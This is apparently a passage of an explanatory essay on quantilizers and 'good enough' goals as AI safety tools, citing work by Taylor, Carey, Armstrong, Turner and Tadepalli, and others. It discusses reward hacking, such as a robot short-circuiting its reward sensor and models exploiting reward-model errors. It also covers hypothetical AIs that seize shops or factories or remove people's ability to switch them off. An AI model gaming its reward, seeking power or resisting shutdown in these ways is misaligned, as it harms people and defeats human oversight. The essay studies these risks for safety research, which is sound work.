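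Suppose a household wants ten pieces of fruit as cheaply as possible, and the base distribution is its past shopping trips. On one trip in a thousand, someone walked out without paying. Stolen fruit costs nothing, so theft ranks first, and a maximizer steals every time. If we count each theft as a harm of 1, the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001. A quantilizer steals on 1 percent of trips with $q=0.1$, on 10 percent with $q=0.01$, and on every trip with $q=0.001$, which makes it no better than the maximizer.

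The general bound follows from the fact that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The theft example reaches this limit exactly. The bound holds even if nobody knows or measures $c$, so it also covers harms that a region has no metric for, such as theft.

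Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that may avoid a well-known objection. A satisficer might build a maximizer and let it do the job, since maximizing is an effective way to get a good enough result. But if people would do this in only one case in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does it in at most one case in 10,000. (Quantilization is also among the decision rules covered by *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).)

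### The most reward for a given limit

No other rule can offer the same guarantee and a higher expected score. Suppose a rule makes some action $a^*$ more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$. If $a^*$ is the only harmful action, the rule's expected harm is more than $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm must therefore give each action a probability of at most $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under these caps, because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With four equally likely actions that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and with $q=0.5$, no action may have a probability above 50 percent. The best rule chooses each of the top two half the time and scores 3.5 on average.

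So a quantilizer maximizes its expected score under a cap on how far it may raise the probability of any action. The guarantee depends on the randomness. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers algorithms that instead choose the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behavior. If the range of actions is continuous, each exact action has probability zero under $D$, so an agent that always takes one of them exceeds every cap. All the harm that the score leaves out could come from that action, and nothing limits how large that harm could be.

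### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is only useful if actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. People would hardly ever try to lower cancer rates by giving patients another fatal disease, so a quantilizer would rarely try it either, even if the idea scored well. But a very accurate prediction of human behavior leaves little to choose from. If a human is predicted to do one thing with 99.9 percent probability, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does anything else at most 1 percent of the time. A vaguer prediction leaves more options, but some may be the predictor's mistakes rather than things a person would do.

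Ordinary actions can also have large side effects, both good and bad. Suppose every action has a hidden effect that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. When a human acts, these effects cancel out on average, but counting only the harmful ones gives an expected harm of 50. For $q=0.1$ the bound is then 500, which is more than the worst possible harm, 100. A quantilizer might keep the base distribution's harms without the benefits that offset them.

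Carey turned this problem into a theorem. Let the true value of an action be $U(a)+I(a)$, where $I$ is everything the designer left out of the score. All the designer knows about $I$ is that its average under the base distribution is at least $-h$. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will still demonstrate it. If $I$ never exceeds some $c\ge0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U+I]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac hq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

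With $c=0$, this is Taylor's bound. For $h=0.001$ and $q=0.1$, the hidden loss is at most 0.01. If hidden benefits can be as large as 1, the bound rises to 9.01, because such benefits could have masked much larger harms in the human's behavior.

The results change if hidden benefits have no upper limit. When hidden harms have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximization or pure imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between. When neither has a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than the human and another less often. If the first has a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, the two could cancel out for the human but not for the rule. Taylor's assumption is reasonable for theft or accidents, where the hidden effects can only make things worse. It is much less convincing for an AI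 that runs a company, since its ordinary decisions can have large unforeseen benefits.

Even when the assumption holds, the designer has to choose $q$. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are no hidden benefits. The quantilizer's average score is $1-q/2$, so the designer can count on a true value of at least

$$1-\frac q2-\frac hq,$$

which is highest at $q=\sqrt{2h}$. For $h=0.001$ this means $q\approx0.045$ and a guaranteed value of about 0.96, while imitation guarantees only 0.50. For $h=0.05$, the best $q$ is about 0.32 and the guarantee falls to 0.68. From $h=0.5$ upward, imitation is best. The designer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the average harm that the score leaves out.

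### One plan or many steps

The guarantee covers one decision. If an agent quantilizes each of $k$ steps separately, the factors multiply:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_k)\;\le\;\frac{D(a_1,\dots,a_k)}{q^k}.$$

With $q=0.1$ and a base harm of 0.001, the limit reaches 1 after three steps, which allows theft with probability 1. To keep the overall factor at 10 over 100 steps, the agent would need $q\approx0.977$ at each step, so it could discard only the worst 2.3 percent of its options each time.

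The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. Suppose it has ten equally likely options on each of two days, worth 1 to 10 points. If it applies $q=0.1$ to each day separately, it picks the best option both days and always scores 20, like a maximizer. If it applies $q=0.1$ to the 100 possible two-day plans, it chooses at random among the ten plans worth at least 17 points. It then scores 18 on average, and no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was originally.

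But the benefit of this approach shrinks as plans get longer, because good and bad days average out. Over 100 days, a random plan scores about 550 points and the top tenth of plans averages about 600, while the best plan scores 1,000. The agent therefore averages about 6 points a day, barely better than the 5.5 it would get by sampling from the base distribution.

Quantilizing each step separately is less of a problem if the total harm is the sum of the harms of individual steps, none of which depends on the other steps. The factor then remains $1/q$ however many steps there are. For example, if each shopping trip leads to at most 0.01 thefts in expectation, a thousand trips lead to at most ten. However, harmless steps can combine into something harmful, as the tokens in a recipe for a poison do. If a language model makes each token at most twice as likely as before, it can make a 100-token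 recipe $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely.

### Tests with faulty rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. Because the cutoff is a fixed reward level instead of a top fraction of states, this agent is also a satisficer that chooses at random.

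Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states has a true reward of $\delta$ or more. If a share $\kappa$ of all states is corrupt and worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best cutoff is $\delta=1-\sqrt\kappa$, which guarantees the agent at least $(1-\sqrt\kappa)^2$ out of 1. This is 0.94 when 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and 0.81 when 1 percent are. A maximizer may get almost nothing under the same conditions, since the corrupt states can look best.

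The result also depends on what the agent treats as an option. Suppose nine of ten actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to a good state. Choosing an action at random leads to the corrupt state 90 percent of the time, while choosing between the two states at random leads there only half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies has the same problem, because many of them may collect their reward in the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that groups policies by the states that provide their reward, but they think building it would take too many resources.

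They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The other tiles were worth 0.1. The average true reward over 100 runs, after a million steps each, was:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (maximizer) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with random choices weighted by estimated value | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
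| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An even draw among the tiles above the cutoff would give averages of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The quantilizers come close to this with two or four goal tiles but fall well short with one. Results also vary a lot between runs. With four goal tiles, an even draw succeeds in four runs out of five and sends the agent to the worthless tile permanently in the other.

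Carey tested quantilizers that learn from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. Each agent received a score that didn't quite match the real goal. In Mountain Car, the score measured how far right a car was, although the goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, the score measured how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, although the goal was to move forward without falling. In Video Pinball, the agent received the game's own score, but Carey subtracted points afterward for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores without normal play. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the faulty score and trained a neural network to copy only the top-ranked ones.

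The quantilizers had better true results than the maximizers in all three tasks, because the maximizers exploited the faulty scores. The Hopper maximizer, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Only the Hopper quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat a network that copied all the demonstrations, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network in the other two tasks. Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball, the only task that satisfied the theorem's assumption about hidden benefits. A lack of data may explain the weaker results. The top 1 percent of the demonstrations amounts to about 38 in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

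Copying the best demonstrations also can't produce anything the demonstrators never did. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AIs says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers of language models already use a method with a similar cap. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the one that a reward model scores highest is returned. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, so the method makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times that of the original model, just as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$.

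This cap doesn't prevent over-optimization. Suppose we rank answers by the reward model's score and give each a percentile between 0 and 1. Up to the 95th percentile, the percentile equals the answer's true quality. Answers above that exploit the reward model and are worth nothing. The expected true quality is then:

| Highest factor by which an answer's probability may rise | Best-of-$n$ | Quantilizer |
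|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0 |

Both methods improve at first and then get worse. The quantilizer declines faster because all of its options lie in the worthless top 5 percent once $q$ is 0.05 or less. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, because the base distribution has a hidden loss of about 0.05, and twenty times that is enough to eliminate all the value.

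Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-$n$ and several related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They compare the decline that strong selection can cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers.

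One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model that was deliberately made wrong about the top 5 percent. A softer version of best-of-$n$ chose among $n$ answers at random, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. With the right weighting, its expected true reward was about 10 percent higher than that of ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on the judgments of a stronger one, with noise in a quarter of the labels. Where over-optimization occurred, the right amount of selection avoided the decline in true reward. If the reward model was always at odds with true quality, the best choice was not to select at all.

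Khalaf and colleagues also show that best-of-$n$ nearly matches the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty if the program first draws the number of answers, $n$, at random from a suitable distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two methods have equal average scores, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. When scores can be arbitrarily large, the KL penalty becomes much weaker than a cap on probabilities.

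### Rare but enormous errors

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. For a quantilizer it is at most $\log(1/q)$, or 2.3 for $q=0.1$. But a model can also have a low KL divergence even if it makes a tiny share of its answers millions of times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the case where the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

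Suppose the reward is true quality plus an error, and the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The chance of an error above 1,000 is then one in a billion. If training raises that chance to 1 percent, the average reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. If training instead raises the chance of an error above a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, the average reward again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and a KL divergence close to zero, yet are no more useful than the original model.

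This is a serious problem for constrained RLHF. With heavy-tailed errors, a model could reach any target average score, even a modest one, by answering normally almost every time and very rarely giving an answer with an enormous false score. Kwa and colleagues predict a similar outcome if the developer makes each extra unit of reward count for less than the last. Once more reward adds little, training does best by bringing the KL divergence close to zero, which leaves almost no real improvement.

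A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ can't rely on this exploit, since it can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most one in ten million. But it may not be useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all options whose score exceeds a threshold, and note that it could represent a satisficer. A quantilizer does the same, with a threshold that depends on $q$. If the errors in the score are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than it does, the average true quality of these options approaches that of the original model as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come from large errors rather than good answers.

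If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, selection works much better, and true quality can rise without limit. Without independence, selection can fail even when the errors are light-tailed. If only answers of ordinary quality have errors, and these errors vary more than true quality does, almost all the highest scores go to ordinary answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of their samples looked roughly like a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so the exploit doesn't seem to work on these models. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimization in similar models, which Kwa and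 colleagues attribute mainly to errors that depend on quality. Heavy tails are more likely when the reward comes from the outside world, such as from trading profits. Capping such a reward removes the exploit, but it also leaves a trading agent with no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a stricter penalty than KL. It depends on the average ratio between new and old probabilities instead of the average logarithm:

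$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Raising a probability from one in a billion to 1 percent gives $C\approx100{,}000$ but a KL divergence of only 0.15, so the stricter penalty penalizes the exploit heavily. Huang and colleagues prove that with this penalty, generating more answers doesn't cause over-optimization, whereas best-of-$n$ gets worse once $n$ is too large. They confirmed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the accuracy of their method didn't decline. Their method's reward model score also stopped rising at a level that depends on the size of the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports steady improvement on the same problems with another cautious method, but warns that too much caution can exclude better answers that are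 only slightly unusual.

The ratio $C$ also limits what any method can achieve. Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the original model's answers, every method has a worst-case shortfall of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ relative to a policy with ratio $C$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=100$, this bound is 0.25. A ratio of 100 is typical when only one answer in a hundred is good enough, so the reward model has to be more accurate when good answers are rarer.

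### A ranking or a boundary

A quantilizer needs a ranking and a base distribution, while a region goal needs a boundary. A boundary can exclude suspiciously high scores, but a quantilizer always keeps the top of its ranking. In the example where answers above the 95th percentile are worthless, a quantilizer with $q=0.2$ has an expected quality of 0.66, while an agent that draws from between the 80th and 95th percentiles reaches 0.875. Setting that agent's upper limit slightly too high, at the 97th percentile, lowers its expected quality to 0.77. The upper limit helps only if the designer knows roughly where the score stops being reliable, and it doesn't help against errors spread over the whole range.

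The two methods can be combined. An agent can draw plans from a trusted base distribution until one of them is likely to lead to an acceptable outcome, and then carry out that plan. If $D(\mathcal{E})$ is the share of the base distribution that passes this test, no plan becomes more than $1/D(\mathcal{E})$ times as likely as before, and the same proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{D(\mathcal{E})}.$$

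If 20 percent of the household's usual trips meet the fruit target and one in a thousand of its usual trips involves theft, the agent steals on at most 0.5 percent of its trips. It chooses at random among the trips that meet the target, without ranking them, so it has no reason to prefer a free apple to a cheap one.

The protection comes from the base distribution, not from randomness itself. An agent that is equally likely to choose any acceptable plan has no comparable limit, because most of the plans a computer can list may be ones no person would consider. The bound also weakens as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the agent needs about a billion draws to find one, and the bound allows up to a billion times the harm that people would normally do.

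## Does a "good enough" goal remove the reason to go to extremes?

The argument for yes is that an agent with a modest goal soon reaches the point where more money, computing power or control over people makes no difference, even though these are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gains something from every extra factory and every extra hour before someone switches it off, while an AI that needs only ten gains nothing from a factory once a shop has delivered them.

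*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) strengthens this case by pointing out that even if power would help an agent reach its goal, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone at any cost to others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In a region goal, metrics for harm could play the role of these other concerns.

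However, a goal that gives an agent no reason to seize a factory may not give it a reason not to, either. Most of the objections start from this problem.

### Becoming a maximizer to get enough

The best-known objection comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, whose *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that needs an expected total of nine paperclips. The agent meets this goal once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. A maximizer would keep making more or, if its payoff stopped rising at some number, would keep counting them to be sure it had reached that number.

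If a satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximizer is an acceptable way to reach its target, because a maximizer with the same abilities would make at least as many paperclips in expectation. It may even be the simplest way if the task is complicated and the rewriting is easy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless there are very well designed rules against them becoming maximizers.

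The argument shows that the goal permits the change, which is less than the title suggests. If the agent can also get nine paperclips without rewriting itself, it has no reason to prefer either course. But a reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which the agent does have a reason. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only

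$$\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 9=8.5.$$

To reach her target, she has to become a maximizer before the show begins. She would then refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to 9.

Sally's problem is that she applies the same target at every step. The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues would solve it without any rewriting. Before the toss, the feasible range is 8.5 to 9, so her target of 9 is at the top. The algorithm keeps the target at the same relative position as the range changes, so after a win, when the range is 9 to 10, it aims for 10. If the target were 8.75, the middle of the first range, it would aim for 9.5 after a win by tossing a coin to choose between the two prizes.

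An agent that plans well therefore doesn't need to become a maximizer, but it may still become one or build one. SatisfIA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might get others to maximize for it. A rule against causing this is outside the project's current scope.

### Any acceptable plan will do

Armstrong later argued that a satisficer has a more basic problem: its behavior is undefined. In his example, an agent only has to press a button to make one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans produce the paperclip, so the goal doesn't distinguish between them.

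A working program will always choose something, but its choice depends on how it searches, which the goal doesn't specify. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. An AI that happens to consider simple plans first would press the button, while one that learned to search for high-scoring plans might find a drastic one first.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether any action with good enough consequences is right. The title of *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) refers to the objection that this standard permits terrible acts as long as the overall result is good enough. The paper also discusses a version in which the effort an action takes partly determines what counts as good enough. For an AI, however, a harmful plan may take no more effort than a harmless one.

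An upper limit rules out some extreme plans. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which has to keep its expected utility between two bounds. It generally can't turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because a maximizer would overshoot the upper bound. Biology also supports limits on both sides. *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* points out that organisms maintain their internal conditions instead of maximizing one quantity. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when it is either too high or too low.

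But the upper limit applies only to the quantity in the goal. Armstrong notes that the agent could still become a maximizer of something else, such as a function that equals 1 when the original utility is in the right range and 0 otherwise. The cream cheese plan also still meets the goal, since it makes exactly one paperclip.

Aiming at a range can also lead an agent to avoid information. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains ten apples, the other is empty, and the agent wants an expected total of five. If it doesn't know which is which, choosing either box gives an expected five. If it looks inside, choosing the full box gives ten and choosing the empty one gives zero. Unless it can toss a coin, it is better off not looking. A maximizer never has this problem, because it can always ignore what it learns. An AI that manages a dangerous machine should gather information, but a goal stated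 in expected totals doesn't always give it a reason to.

Adding more metrics narrows the choice further. In the discussion of Armstrong's first post, one reader argued that an agent with many targets will find it hard to do anything extreme, because pushing one quantity very far tends to spoil another. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one. If two quantities $U_1$ and $U_2$ must reach the levels $N_1$ and $N_2$, the agent can require

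$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(U_1-N_1,\;U_2-N_2)\bigr]\ge 0.$$

Armstrong's combined target is stricter than asking for two expected totals, however. Sending the truck to one of the two villages by a fair coin toss meets both expected targets but fails the combined one, because every trip leaves one village short. The reader's point also still holds after the reduction, since the combined target is harder to reach by extreme means when it includes more of what people care about. But it protects only those things and whatever is closely tied to them.

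### One more safeguard

Some modest-sounding goals still reward every extra precaution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An AI that has to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computers to maximize its probability of success. It needs only one proof, but more computers always make finding that proof a little more likely.

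Suppose an agent has to obtain ten paperclips and has two plans. Ordering them from a shop works with probability 0.99. Taking control of the shop, the roads and everyone who might interfere works with probability 0.9999. If the agent must make success as likely as possible, it chooses the second plan, because

$$0.9999-0.99=0.0099>0.$$

The gain is less than one percentage point, but nothing else counts toward the goal. An agent that needs a success rate of at least 0.99 has no reason to prefer the second plan. But if the user asks for 0.9999, the first plan no longer qualifies and the agent has to use the second. A strict threshold can therefore require the same behavior as maximization.

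A bounded payoff still helps when the agent maximizes its chance of success. If ordering from the shop has a 0.99 chance of success, no plan, however drastic, can add more than 0.01. If the designer subtracts 0.02 for taking control of other people's property, the agent will order from the shop. A penalty that small wouldn't deter an agent that earns a point for every paperclip, because a factory could bring it millions of points. This works only if the designer has thought of the right penalties and a mild plan already works well. If the shop delivers only half the time, a drastic plan can add almost 0.5, and a penalty of 0.02 is far too low to deter the agent.

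Putting an upper limit on the probability of success wouldn't help, because it wouldn't restrict the agent's methods, which are the source of the danger. If the user asks for a success rate between 0.98 and 0.995, the agent can seize the shop and then deliberately do nothing 1 percent of the time, which gives a rate of about 0.99.

### When people object to the goal

An AI may also have a limited goal that people don't want it to achieve. A reader of SatisfIA's posts gave the example of an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips. If people find out, they will switch it off, so the surest way to get the paperclips may be to take away people's power to stop it. The reader argued that the problem is conflict between goals, and that maximization has little to do with it.

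How serious this is depends on the reading of the goal. Say the AI should make a trillion paperclips, and people will stop it before it makes any with a probability of 60 percent. Under a threshold reading with a required success rate of 95 percent, it has to reduce the chance of being stopped to 5 percent. If it must maximize its probability of success, it has a reason to remove even the last small chance. Under the expected-total reading it has another way out, since it can plan to make 2.5 trillion paperclips whenever nobody stops it:

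$$0.4\times 2.5\text{ trillion}=1\text{ trillion}.$$

It then has no need to resist anyone, although the people who objected to one trillion would hardly prefer this.

An agent that only wants to buy ten pieces of fruit faces little conflict, because few people would try to stop it. A modest goal can even make conflict less attractive. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, one reader suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world because doing so would provoke opposition and might fail. This is a good argument when the agent can get what it needs peacefully and has something to lose.

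Heitzig replied to the paperclip example that an AI should refuse tasks likely to conflict with other people's foreseeable goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggested that a human jury might have to approve the AI's plans. These safeguards would address the objection directly, but a designer could add both to a maximizer, so the protection doesn't come from using regions. Heitzig still wants regions because he expects such a jury to reject almost every task that asks for a maximum.

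The objections apply to the different readings as follows:

| Goal | Turning into a maximizer of the same quantity | Many acceptable plans | Endless safeguards | Conflict with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at or above a level | Allowed | Yes | No | Can resist or overproduce |
| Expected total exactly at a level | Ruled out, unless the level is the maximum | Yes | No | Can resist or overproduce |
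| Success with at least a stated probability | Allowed | Yes | Only up to the threshold | Must resist if people stop it too often |
| Highest possible probability of success | Already a maximizer | Only among ties | Yes | Has a reason to resist any interference |

Of the ways to interpret a "good enough" goal, aiming at an exact expected total avoids the most objections. But it is also the one that lets an AI choose randomly between extremes, such as making no tea or twenty cups, so it doesn't guarantee moderate behavior either.

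### More options on one side

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise a more general objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They argue that the risk comes from how many outcomes require power, and that agents can tend toward these outcomes without maximizing anything.

In one example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost catches him, or right, where he survives and gets either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. A fruit is worth the most in four of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives in those four and lets the ghost catch it in the other two.

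Turner and Tadepalli treat the list of scores as a setting that someone can change. Let $A$ be the single outcome on the left and $B$ the two on the right. A decision rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed way of swapping the scores makes it favor $B$ whenever it favored $A$ before the swap. The rule is retargetable in $n$ ways if there are $n$ such swaps and no two of them ever produce the same list. Pac-Man has two, because the ghost's score can be swapped with the apple's or the cherry's.

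The theorem says that in any family of lists that differ only by such rearrangements,

$$\#\{\text{lists that favor }B\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\text{lists that favor }A\}.$$

The proof works by counting. Each list that favors $A$ corresponds to $n$ lists that favor $B$, and none of these are counted twice. If surviving leads to 500 times as many outcomes of the same kind as the alternative, the lists that favor surviving outnumber those that favor the alternative by at least 500 to 1.

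A rule doesn't have to maximize for this to work. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the theorem covers agents that minimize their score, satisficers that choose at random among all options above a threshold, and quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. More generally, it covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected scores of the options. Goals bounded on both sides fall under it too, if the agent chooses at random within the bounds. For Pac-Man's six lists, the results are:

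| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest score | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among scores of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among scores from 3 to 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilize with $q=1/3$ and equal base probabilities | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The upper limit changes which outcome the agent picks, but the count is the same as for a maximizer. The least demanding rule, which accepts everything, favors survival under every list because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The same counting works for a region with several metrics if we swap the outcomes in all metrics together.

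The result for quantilizers depends heavily on the assumption that every outcome has the same base probability. Suppose the base distribution comes from a beginner whom the ghost catches 98 percent of the time and who gets each of the two fruits 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ is then caught at least 80 percent of the time, whichever outcome has the highest score, because the fruits make up only 2 percent of the base distribution and can fill at most a fifth of the top tenth. With a base distribution like this, the quantilizer's choices depend more on the trusted behavior than on the number of outcomes.

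The random choice in these examples is also between final outcomes rather than individual moves. A Pac-Man who moves at random will probably run into a ghost early on, but one who picks a random final outcome and carries out a plan for it usually has to survive long enough to reach it.

This is why Turner and Tadepalli expect the problem to grow with ability. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player has to explore many rooms. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it seek anything outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to reach many more outcomes, and changing the rewards can redirect it to them. In general, an AI that can do many different jobs is more useful and more retargetable.

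### What "most goals" leaves out

The theorem counts rearranged lists of scores without accounting for how likely each list is. Thorstad makes this point against the 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli extend. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing and his ability to learn about right and wrong make some values much more likely than others, and he expects the same of a well-trained AI.

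Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. Models normally represent being switched off as a single state that the agent can't leave. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never return to the outside world. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

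If ten harmless dream outcomes replace the ghost on Pac-Man's left, and all twelve outcomes have different scores, a maximizer goes left under ten of every twelve lists of scores, instead of one in three. If counting states this way predicts what an agent will do, we can make AIs safe by offering them many harmless dreams. If we think a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as more or less the same, we can't predict its behavior by counting states, and the original conclusion about avoiding shutdown loses its support.

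I think the theorem is still useful because it rules out the idea that an agent becomes safe, regardless of its goal, just because it stops maximizing. The count is also a reasonable warning when designers have very little idea which scores a trained system has. But it isn't a probability of disaster, and Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove we will build AIs that seek power over the world. They list cases where the results don't apply or aren't worrying, including an AI whose goals match human interests and a rule that no one can retarget.

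The region goals people would write are also far from random. "Ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros" assigns similar values to similar shopping trips. Randomly rearranging its scores would make one trip acceptable and an almost identical one unacceptable, which nobody would ask for. For such a goal, the plans the region admits in the real environment and the way the agent chooses between them matter more.

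### Choosing a mild plan on purpose

Heitzig responds to the theorem by saying that his algorithms don't choose at random from everything acceptable. That alone doesn't exempt them, since the theorem also covers many rules that involve no randomness. But it covers those rules only if they choose based on expected scores alone. A rule that also considers how a plan works, or what else the plan changes, can fall outside the theorem.

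If the Pac-Man who accepts any score of at least 3 must also let the ghost catch him whenever that is acceptable, he survives in only two of the six lists, because being caught scores 5 or 10 in the other four. The equivalent rule for a real system would be to prefer plans that leave people able to switch it off. Safety criteria can help only when more than one available outcome is acceptable, so the rule makes no difference to the Pac-Man who needs a score from 3 to 7, because he has only one acceptable outcome in each list.

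SatisfIA looks for criteria that don't require the designer to spell out human values, such as how much an agent changes its environment, how unusual its behavior is and how drastically it could alter the world.

One criterion that Heitzig's team has proposed is disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. Unpredictability here means Shannon entropy, which is high when many courses of events are about equally likely. One way to calculate the potential $V(s)$ of a state is to start at the end of the episode, where it is zero, and work backwards:

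$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[V(s')-\log p(s'\mid s,a)\bigr],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

In a world without chance, the potential is the natural logarithm of the number of ways the agent could continue. If buying apples at the corner shop leaves eight possible continuations, the potential is about 2.1. If taking over a warehouse leaves 8,000, it is about 9.0. An agent that prefers low values goes to the shop. Under this criterion, a large set of options counts against an action, which is the opposite of the tendency in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

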